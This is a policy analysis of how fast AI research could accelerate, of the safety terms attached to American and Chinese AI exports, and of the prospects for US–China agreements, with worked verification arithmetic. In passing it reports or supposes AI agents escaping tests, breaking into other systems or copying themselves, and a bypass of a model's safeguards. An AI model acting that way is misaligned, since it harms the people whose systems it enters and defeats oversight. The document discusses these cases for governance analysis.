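A one-time doubling of speed is much less alarming than progress that keeps getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI could cause a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stop growing. The loop works as follows:

1. Researchers find more efficient algorithms, which need less computing power for the same result.
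2. The algorithms make possible more capable models.
3. The models make research more productive, which leads to better algorithms.

Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of the loop's steps multiply to more than 1, and the loop fades out if they multiply to less than 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration requires each additional point on Epoch AI's capability index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9 percent since coding agents appeared.

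Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point made research 15 percent more productive, a doubling would make research about twice as productive, just enough to keep progress going at the same rate. At 9 percent a point, research becomes only about 1.5 times as productive, so the loop has roughly 60 percent of the strength needed to sustain that rate.

The estimate depends on weak data, including engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues assume that total research effort triples every year, but they don't know how laboratories divide their spending. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort grew faster than assumed without a matching rise in algorithmic progress, the threshold would be higher than 15 percent.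 But AI's contribution has been growing, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

Alan Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, when AI does all the research. They estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. If a day of expert research takes about 500,000 tokens, the company could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times lower or higher. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

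Such a workforce would keep accelerating if r, the return to research effort, is above 1, because new researchers would then more than offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The paper cites estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At the average values behind those estimates, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. A follower four months behind would trail by less than one doubling at the start and by about four and a half at the end of that period.

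But two of the three estimates have ranges that extend below 1, where progress would fade. They also come from years when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of about 1 for a similar quantity, which would put a fully automated laboratory close to the dividing line. There are also practical limits, since a large training run can take three months and researchers may need bigger experiments as models grow.

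The two September papers are therefore compatible, because the loop could be too weak today and strong enough after full automation. Acceleration could also come in spurts. If AI improves one part of training almost as far as possible, the parts it cannot improve will limit further progress. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, limited to work whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming. Hacking is partly this kind of work, because an attacker can quickly see whether an exploit works. A narrow acceleration might therefore greatly increase cyber risk while hardly changing most of the economy.

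### Fast and slow forecasts

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather keep such a system than the best human research team in the world. They changed their forecast mostly in response to METR's report on Anthropic, so the change should not count as separate evidence of acceleration.

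The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a great deal in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that AI would take over all coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By April 2026, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the speed in their AI 2027 scenario, and they later raised this estimate to 75 percent. They deserve credit for checking their predictions, but another report like METR's could easily move the date again.

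The method is also uncertain. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) accept that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would mean AI can replace a company's programmers. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work, which avoids that problem but relies on figures that companies mostly report themselves.

Some evidence also supports slower forecasts. In a simple METR model that IFP cites, AI automates over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, not 2027. Even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. Training data may run short, and skill in mathematics may not carry over to work without clear answers. Naam's data suggest that the gap between test results and everyday usefulness is growing. But slow real-world use in late 2026 is weak evidence about 2030, and proponents of slower forecasts still have to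 explain why AI's share of research has grown so quickly.

Companies' own statements lean towards the fast view. In the post *2027*, the blogger therandomarchivist reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin described the company in October as "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill", and that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. The people making such statements know the unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress.

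Based on current evidence, a takeoff lasting months or a few years is likely enough that governments should plan for it, though a slower one is also quite possible.

### Choosing a policy without knowing the speed

Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to pick the scenario they think most likely, then check whether each policy would do serious damage in the other scenarios and whether they could reverse it. Promoting open-weight versions of the most capable models does poorly on this test, because nobody can recall them if progress turns out to be fast. Tighter security around model weights and stronger biological defences would be useful at any speed. Chip controls are easier to reverse, though they may add to a rival's fear while they are in place.

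IFP proposes a plan that takes effect only if the danger appears. Governments would define in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, they would encourage it to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. This would combine restraint at the frontier with faster adoption, and it would have few downsides if the acceleration never came. IFP also wants stronger chip controls to extend the American lead and gain time, so its plan includes elements of all three positions.

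Choosing a threshold that gives enough warning is difficult. In Gan's 18-month scenario, AI makes the first half of its progress in about 15 months and the second half in about three. Three quarters of the total danger falls in those last three months. A government that waited until the halfway point to act would have about three months left, less than the 120 days the Super Intelligence Force has to write its first report.

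## The AI rules that travel with American and Chinese exports

A government that sets thresholds for dangerous AI research can enforce them only on developers within its reach. Most countries import their most capable AI, so their protection depends partly on the terms that come with it. The United States and China both want other countries to adopt their technology and their ideas about governing it, but so far few of the terms either attaches to its exports address catastrophic risk. American terms mostly concern who may supply and use the technology, and Chinese open-weight models come with hardly any terms.

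### The American programme

In July 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of the whole AI stack. The aim, according to the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), is worldwide adoption of American "technologies, standards, and governance models". In its AI Action Plan, published at the same time, the administration promised help for deals that "meet U.S.-approved security requirements and standards" (quoted in IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*).

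The Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose export packages from April to June 2026. Every package must cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security, and applications for users such as hospitals or schools (International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). Companies submitted 78 applications (International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). On 16 November the department chose 33 groups, with 19 lead companies among them, including Microsoft and IBM (The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*).

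American commercial diplomats will offer these packages to foreign buyers from a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). "SI" is the government's new abbreviation for AI. The companies get introductions to foreign governments, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for federal finance, but no guarantee of a licence or a sale.

Most of the entry conditions concern ownership. Nobody from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may own the model or join the group. American parts should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. An American company can include another country's open-weight model if it handles deployment and support itself, so a French model could qualify but Alibaba's Qwen could not.

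Each group also has to describe its privacy and security measures and the cybersecurity standards they meet. These standards protect a system from intruders. A hospital package could encrypt patient records, restrict logins and record every access, and still include a model that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Good cybersecurity helps prevent a catastrophe, because it makes models harder to steal or hijack. But neither the required contents of a proposal nor the selection criteria mention tests for dangerous capabilities or incident reports. The nearest thing is a reference to "other risk-mitigation considerations", which officials could interpret broadly.

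How much this omission matters depends on the model. Salesforce's package runs AI agents on Salesforce's own models and those of other developers. A frontier model with access to a power company's network might pose a catastrophic risk, but an agent that answers customer complaints with a small model poses almost none.

On 30 November the department opened a second route, for groups that form around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires, so a sale of only models and applications might not have to include the security layer.

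Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would make anyway. Such deals also give the government little bargaining power to ask for safety testing in return for loans and faster licences, because the companies would make the sales without that help.

The terms on chips are much stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. The bureau threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. It lists weapons of mass destruction among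 its reasons, but because the rule works by excluding customers, a data centre could train an equally dangerous model for a customer elsewhere, without any safety tests, and still comply.

The November rule also removed an export control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The control was one of the few US export rules aimed at AI models themselves, but it belonged to a Biden-era framework that the government had never enforced, so removing it changed little in practice.

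### The Chinese offer

In the same month as Trump's order, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. It also offers to train officials and engineers in poorer countries. These are diplomatic initiatives, and someone in Nairobi who downloads Qwen does not have to agree to any of them. They would affect a particular model only if a developer, a buyer or a buyer's government turned them into requirements.

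Chinese companies also sell complete systems. Georgetown Law describes packages that combine hardware, cloud services, training and finance with help from the Chinese state. Kyle Chan told Congress that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were expanding their AI cloud services abroad, particularly in emerging markets.

Rules can spread along with such systems. Georgetown Law cites the legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz, who call this the "Beijing Effect". In their account, many governments seek Chinese infrastructure and then imitate Chinese data policy because they want more control over their own data and industries. They may require companies to store data inside the country, restrict transfers abroad or give security agencies access to telecoms networks. Because these rules concern data and state power, a country could adopt all of them without checking whether an AI model can help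 build a weapon.

Open-weight models spread with even fewer conditions. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. According to RAND figures that Georgetown Law cites, China's share of the global market for language models rose from about 3 to 13 percent after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, with the largest gains in developing countries and those with closer ties to China.

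China's proposed ban on exporting AI that can attack critical infrastructure may be the Chinese measure most likely to affect catastrophic risk abroad. If the ban leads developers to remove dangerous skills before release, as Tencent and Moonshot have begun to do, every foreign user gets the less dangerous model without having to sign a contract.

### The terms compared

| Issue | Package in the American programme | Downloaded Chinese open-weight model |
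|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment testing | Not in the selection criteria, though leading developers have voluntary testing agreements | Up to the developer |
| Incident reporting | Not in the selection criteria | The developer usually cannot see incidents |
| Access controls | Export licences can restrict users and uses | None after the download |
| Human control of AI agents | Up to the buyer and the companies involved | Up to the buyer |
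| Content rules | Not in the selection criteria | Whatever the developer trained into the model |
| Withdrawal of service | The developer can cut off a hosted model, and the US government can order it to | Nobody can withdraw the copy |

Some of these differences come from how a model is hosted rather than which country it comes from, since a ministry that rents a model from Alibaba's cloud also depends on its supplier.

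A buyer of hosted American AI often gets more protection than the programme requires, because the developer adds its own filters and monitoring. But the developer can change these whenever it likes, and the buyer's government may have no way to check them.

The Medicare breach shows why a buyer might want incident reporting in the contract. After discovering the breach, OpenAI took 30 days to tell the Australian government. If the agent had copied itself to other systems, a month's delay could have made it much harder to contain.

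### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official later confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

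The order did not explain the government's concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the method exposed a few minor, known software flaws, and it said other public models could find them without a bypass. This account comes from a company that was losing business, and outsiders have not seen the government's evidence. If the method was as dangerous as officials apparently feared, shutting the model down the same evening was a sensible precaution.

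Buyers had no say in the suspension, which came when the two models were only days old. According to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*, Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected cyber defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers. The suspension took a defensive tool away from some of the people best placed to use it. The order covered British users as fully as anyone else, even though the US government and UK AISI had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release.

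Many companies use a model indirectly, through software that sends it requests automatically. The National Law Review advised them to find every such connection and consider rerouting it. A firm in Manila could have bought a scheduling tool from a local supplier and not known that the tool relied on Fable 5 until it failed. Fortune reported in July that the suspension lasted several weeks.

Suppose one hospital had used Fable 5 to organise its operations, and another had used a Qwen model on its own servers. The first would have lost its system that evening, while the second's would have kept working. But if researchers later discovered that both models could help somebody start a pandemic, only Fable 5 could be taken away from attackers. The power to withdraw a model makes the world safer but also makes the buyer's supply less secure, so a buyer thinking mainly of its own supply has a reason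 to choose the less controllable model.

Governments could reduce this conflict without giving up the power. They could publish their grounds for suspending a model, tell allied governments why they had acted, and let customers move to an older model with similar functions. Anthropic's customers could still switch to its older models in June because those kept running.

### How importing countries respond

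Governments had begun to worry about depending on foreign suppliers before the suspension. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes a push for self-reliance that accelerated in 2025 and early 2026. It finds that countries are reconsidering which foreign suppliers they use, and that some will accept higher costs or less mature technology to reduce their dependence. It expects the market to become more fragmented as a result.

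Responses differ greatly. Qatar has moved closer to the United States, and the deal announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) allows it to import tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced American chips. Chan reports that developers in Japan, an American ally, are building on models from Chinese companies. They can easily combine suppliers because Chinese open-weight models run on American chips.

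The American programme makes some allowance for countries that want their own industry. In exceptional cases, a foreign "national champion" can provide the chips or the model in a package for its home country. This might persuade a government to stay with American technology for the other layers. It could also bring into wide use a model that no American agency has tested, because the selection criteria do not include testing.

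Other governments have written their own rules. Australia's July 2026 guidance on AI agents goes further on human control than the American selection criteria do, but it is only advice. In Europe, the rules that deal most directly with catastrophic risk come from the importer. The European Union's AI Act is binding, and it requires developers that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents.

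### Whether a large supplier can set a safety floor

Supporters of exporting the American stack can argue that a supplier with most of the market could make safety a condition of sale. Critics reply that one that has to compete for buyers will drop any condition that costs it sales. Either can be right, depending on how easily the buyer can buy from someone else.

Suppose an American system is worth 100 to a ministry and a Chinese one 80. The ministry will accept American safety conditions that reduce the American system's value by up to 20. A ministry that has already installed the American system would also have to pay to replace it, so it will accept a larger reduction.

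| Invented case | American system | Chinese system | Cost of switching | Costliest condition the buyer will accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buyer, large American advantage | 100 | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| New buyer, small American advantage | 100 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Existing customer, small American advantage | 100 | 95 | 15 | 20 |

The first two rows support the frontier-first view that a lead provides influence, and the third supports the adoption-first view that an installed base does. But buyers who expect a supplier to exploit the cost of switching may avoid that supplier from the start, and the June suspension gave them a reason to. Gan's model suggests that locking customers in also makes winning more valuable, which encourages developers to hurry.

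The American programme is aimed at buyers like those in the second row. Proposals generally have a stronger case if they target markets where American help could influence whether buyers choose American technology or technology from a country of concern. In such a market, even a safety condition that is easy to meet could lose the sale. There is little direct evidence that this has happened, though, because the programme has hardly any safety conditions. Safety might also attract some customers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick already advertises American AI as "trusted", and independent tests for dangerous capabilities would give foreign buyers a better reason to believe that claim.

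Chips are a more promising place than models to set minimum standards. Georgetown Law cites an estimate that one company controls roughly 80 percent of the world market for AI chips. The November rule shows that the United States is willing to use this position to regulate data centres in other countries, even after they have bought the chips. The United States could use the same licences to require anyone training a very capable model to test it first and report serious incidents. This would cover only new, large projects, since people can run existing open-weight models on chips they already own.

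The opportunity may not last. Chan reports that Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90 percent or more of it before 2023. Chinese companies would need to make many more chips to compete seriously abroad, but if they do, foreign buyers will have an alternative to American chips.

China's large share of open-weight downloads gives it much less power over existing users, so any minimum safety standard it set would have to apply before release.

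A large buyer can avoid the supplier's problem by imposing the same condition on every supplier. If American and Chinese systems each have to pass a test that costs the buyer 10, an American advantage of 5 remains 5, and neither supplier gains by leaving the test out. The European Union has a big enough market to insist on this. Smaller countries might manage it by buying together. Georgetown Law recommends pooled purchases of computing power with shared security standards, although its proposal is meant for American allies. Such a group could add dangerous-capability tests to its standards, but it would have no practical way to stop someone within its borders from downloading a model that had failed them.

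## What each strategy does to the chances of a US–China safety agreement

A country that imports AI can refuse an unsafe model but can't stop a foreign laboratory from training one. Limits on training would have to come mainly from the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers work. By the end of November 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI risks, to warn each other of AI incidents and to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Nothing they had announced would slow AI development. One explanation is that American leaders have described AI as a race for so long that they find it hard to negotiate over its pace.

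### How AI became a race in Washington

Transformer says the American fear of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that Altman's claim was a sales pitch.

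Companies also used the race to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that American firms would fall behind Chinese ones if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, said the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

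Meanwhile, beating China at AI became official US policy. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former Google CEO, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed chip export controls in October 2022, and after ChatGPT appeared, many officials came to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently. Trump's advisers also wanted to beat China, but several of them doubted that AGI was near, so they defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. US officials have therefore justified both frontier-first and adoption-first policies as ways to beat China.

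Transformer's historical article is also an argument against the race story. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, previously supported some of the research groups that shaped Biden's policy. The article discloses this and still criticises those groups' ideas, which makes it somewhat more credible.

### Whether talk of a race prevents agreement

The article argues that the race story undermines cooperation. Its examples suggest that the story can make people who propose limits look as if they are helping the rival. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The story may also weaken advocates of limits in the other country. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the new US AI plan, which opens by describing a race for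 "global dominance", made it very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules to make their case.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) also argues that the idea of a race to a decisive advantage is false but could become true, because China may start racing if it believes that the United States is. Transformer offers three pieces of evidence that China had not started. China's AI Plus plan does not mention AGI, its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths to general AI, and the government has not gathered the country's computing power into one project. The last is the most persuasive because it concerns what the government does rather than what it publishes.

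The opposing view is that rivals can make agreements without trusting each other or ending their contest, as long as both fear the same outcome. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and in August they and Britain signed a treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which were harder to detect from abroad, because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections to allow. The arms race continued, and both countries kept testing underground for more than 25 years. China refused to sign the treaty and exploded its first bomb in 1964.

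The events of 2026 partly fit this pattern. Talks in May about AI guardrails followed the alarm over Mythos, and the September agreement on an incident channel followed the attack on Hugging Face. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", when growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. But each step also coincided with a summit that the two presidents had other reasons to hold, so the order of events is weak evidence that fear caused these steps.

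Trump also kept using the language of a race. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Race framing therefore doesn't make agreement impossible, but it plausibly limits what the two countries can agree on, because a leader who expects the winner to take everything can accept a hotline much more easily than a limit on how fast AI is developed.

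### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September, officials held what Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) calls the two countries' first AI dialogue. It took place alongside trade negotiations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes as candid and constructive.

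During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the presidents made the dialogue official. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI, and that the two countries will set up a channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the dialogue and the channel in nearly the same words, but schedules the next exchange "by November" rather than "in November", as the Chinese text does.

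Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

On 10 November Bessent described a more ambitious agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings.

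Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times).

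The agreement between Trump and Xi on military AI is broader but vaguer than the November 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi, which said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. For example, an officer might spend only a minute approving a list of a thousand targets drawn up by an AI system, and the governments would have to decide whether that is enough.

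Whether the promised November exchange took place depends partly on what the governments meant by it. The Korea Times took the phrase to mean the presidents' own meeting, which Bessent had said would advance the dialogue. On that reading, the exchange happened on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session, where any exchange of testing methods would have to happen. Trump announced joint guardrails without releasing a text, giving a date or explaining how they would apply.

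### Chip controls and the refusal to slow down

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on advanced chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month. Bessent was promoting safety cooperation in public, but NDTV also reports that his Treasury helped draft the latest American curbs on China's access to computing power.

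Neither government has offered to slow down. Before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)). After the summit, he said the United States would not put on the brakes (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). Beijing had already dismissed Amodei's proposal to slow the pace while keeping the chip controls in place. Xi talks about human control and cooperation, but China could pursue both while developing AI as fast as it can.

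Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. He announced joint guardrails a day later. The two positions can be reconciled, because a deal between two countries would let him avoid a worldwide regulator, including the international AI organisation that China has proposed. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. This fairly describes American policy in November, and it suggests that China is likely to refuse agreements that would preserve that advantage.

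### Possible agreements, from the easiest to the hardest

| Agreement | What each side gives up | How the other side could check | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Almost nothing | Send regular test messages | Agreed in principle |
| Incident notice | Some secrecy about failures | Compare the notices with incidents that others discover | Agreed in principle, with no published threshold |
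| Shared testing | Secrecy about methods, and perhaps about models | Repeat the tests on the same model | Bessent expected an exchange of practices |
| Limits on training | Speed, and perhaps a lead | Count chips, watch data centres and inspect computing records | Not among the announced agreements |

The understanding on military decisions doesn't fit this order. It was easy to make because neither army wants a machine to start a war, but it is almost impossible to check. A drone that needs a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other within minutes.

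#### A hotline

Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials might mistake this for a US government attack, and US officials could call on a hotline within the hour to explain that it was an accident. Both sides can easily check that a hotline works, and operators on the Washington–Moscow line test it every hour. China would find it harder to check whether the explanation is true, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing.

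The government also can't call until it knows what has happened. In July OpenAI took four days after Hugging Face's public warning to find that its own agents were responsible, and a hotline would have been little use until then. A US rule requiring companies to report escaped agents to the government within hours would probably make the hotline more useful than better equipment would.

#### Incident notices

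A duty to report goes further than a hotline because each government has to admit failures that the other might never discover. The two sides would first need to agree which incidents to report. A simple rule would cover any AI agent that enters a computer system in the other country without permission. The first notice could give the time, the kind of system and whether the agent was back under control. It could leave out the software flaw the agent used, since the other government might exploit it.

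Nobody can inspect an incident they haven't heard of, but victims and outside researchers find some incidents independently. Suppose, for illustration, that they find 40 percent. A country that hides one incident has a 60 percent chance of keeping it secret. If it hides five, the chance that all of them stay secret is 0.6^5, or about 8 percent. Independent discovery is therefore fairly good at exposing repeated concealment but bad at exposing a single important lie. The real discovery rate may be low. In the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed, neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

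#### Shared testing

The two governments could share testing methods or results, or let each other test unreleased models. Methods are the easiest to check. If American testers describe a test for whether a model tries to disable its monitoring, Chinese testers can run the test on an open-weight model both sides have and compare scores.

Test results require more trust, since a company could test a cautious version of a model and release a different one. One remedy is a hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. The developer publishes the hash with its test results, and an inspector later recalculates it from the weights in use. The inspector needs access to the developer's servers but doesn't have to take the weights away.

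Some tests are dangerous to share. A good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen contains much of what an attacker needs to know, and a good hacking test may reveal what a country's own cyber forces can do. Tests for loss of control, such as whether a model hides its actions or copies itself without permission, would be better to share first because they have less military value. Letting a rival test an unreleased model is much more difficult, since repeated access could allow distillation.

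#### Limits on training

A limit on training could cost a country its lead, so each side would want strong evidence that the other was complying. The best thing to count is computing power. Suppose the two countries ban any training run that uses more than 10^27 calculations:

1. A modern chip can perform about 10^15 calculations a second. If it does useful work 40 percent of the time, it completes about 3.5 × 10^19 a day.
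2. The banned run would therefore take about 29 million chip-days, for example 290,000 chips for 100 days.
3. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, those chips would draw about 400 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station.

Satellites can spot a site that large, and its power lines and cooling equipment are hard to disguise. A party cheating with only 10,000 hidden chips would need almost eight years.

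The two countries would have to keep lowering the limit for it to stay useful. If better algorithms cut the necessary computing power to a third each year, after three years a developer could get the same capability by running about 10,700 chips for 100 days. As the limit fell, inspectors would have to visit many more data centres.

A satellite also can't tell whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find out, inspectors would need records of what the chips had done, and they could re-run small samples to check the records. If a developer secretly used 5 percent of its declared chips for a banned run, checking 60 chips at random would give about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This works only if the developer can't falsify the records, and a random check of declared chips can't find an undeclared data centre.

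Inspections can be periodic rather than constant. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a secret race produced a lead equal to half the time it stayed hidden, so thorough checks every three months would limit the lead to about six weeks.

### How frontier-first policy affects an agreement

Even with inspections, a country might cheat if it has enough to gain. Suppose it gains G if nobody notices and loses L if the other side finds out and the race resumes. If q is the chance of being caught, the average gain from cheating is (1 − q)G − qL. A country that cares only about this average complies when q is greater than G/(G + L).

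| Invented case | Gain (G) | Loss (L) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner dominates | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| The winner dominates, but both sides fear losing control | 120 | 360 | 25% |
| The winner gains a modest advantage | 20 | 40 | 33% |

A frontier-first government tends to believe the first row, so it will demand very intrusive inspections or refuse to sign. The second row supports the arms-control argument, because a government that fears a renewed race enough can resist even a large prize. A government could hold both beliefs, which may explain why Trump called for guardrails and spoke of winning at the same press conference.

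Frontier-first policy has advantages for arms control. When a few companies in two countries do the most dangerous work, only two governments have to agree, and each can give orders to its own companies. Very few manufacturers make the most advanced chips, so sales records are a starting point for counting them. Licences required under the November rule could add to those records.

But the same controls discourage China from taking part. To join a system of inspections, China would have to say how many advanced chips it has and where they are. As long as the United States restricts those chips, an honest answer would expose smuggling routes and rented data centres that American officials could then close. An amnesty for declared chips might solve this, but it would mean accepting some past evasion. The controls also encourage China to produce its own chips, which American sales records do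 not cover. Trump acknowledged this effect on 20 November, saying, "If we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ).

The leading country has its own reason to avoid serious limits. The Straits Times reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent planned in May to adopt "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" on AI and then "roll those out to the world". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States wanted to write the rules and stay ahead under them.

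The chances of agreement depend partly on whether a training limit is a ceiling or a speed limit. A ceiling would stop both countries at the same level of capability, so the follower would catch up and the leader would lose its advantage. If a speed limit held both to the same pace instead, the follower would stay behind. The United States, as the leader, would therefore prefer a speed limit, and China a ceiling. Accepting a ceiling would mean giving up a lead of about six months, or far more if the United States were three years ahead. A larger lead may therefore make the leader less willing to accept the form of limit that the follower could sign, contrary to Aschenbrenner's and Bessent's view that strength brings agreement. The first American–Soviet limits on long-range missiles, in 1972, came after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

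### How adoption-first policy affects an agreement

If power comes from using AI well over decades, a secret training run brings only a modest advantage, as in the last row of the table. A government that believed this could accept weaker inspections and would lose less by pausing to test. This is the best argument that adoption-first thinking helps diplomacy, and it applies most clearly to China, if China wants AI for its factories and hospitals.

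American adoption policy aims for most of the world to use American technology, which makes the US and China compete for each foreign customer. Roytburg notes that Beijing was courting other countries with open-source AI at the time of the September dialogue. This competition makes safety tests hard to share, because a developer can lose sales over a bad result. After CAISI published its tests of DeepSeek, the US Commerce Secretary used them to warn against relying on foreign AI. Chinese officials would have little reason to help with a joint test if they expected the US to use the result to promote American AI. The governments could agree to exchange results privately at first and give developers time to fix faults, though foreign users would then learn about those faults later.

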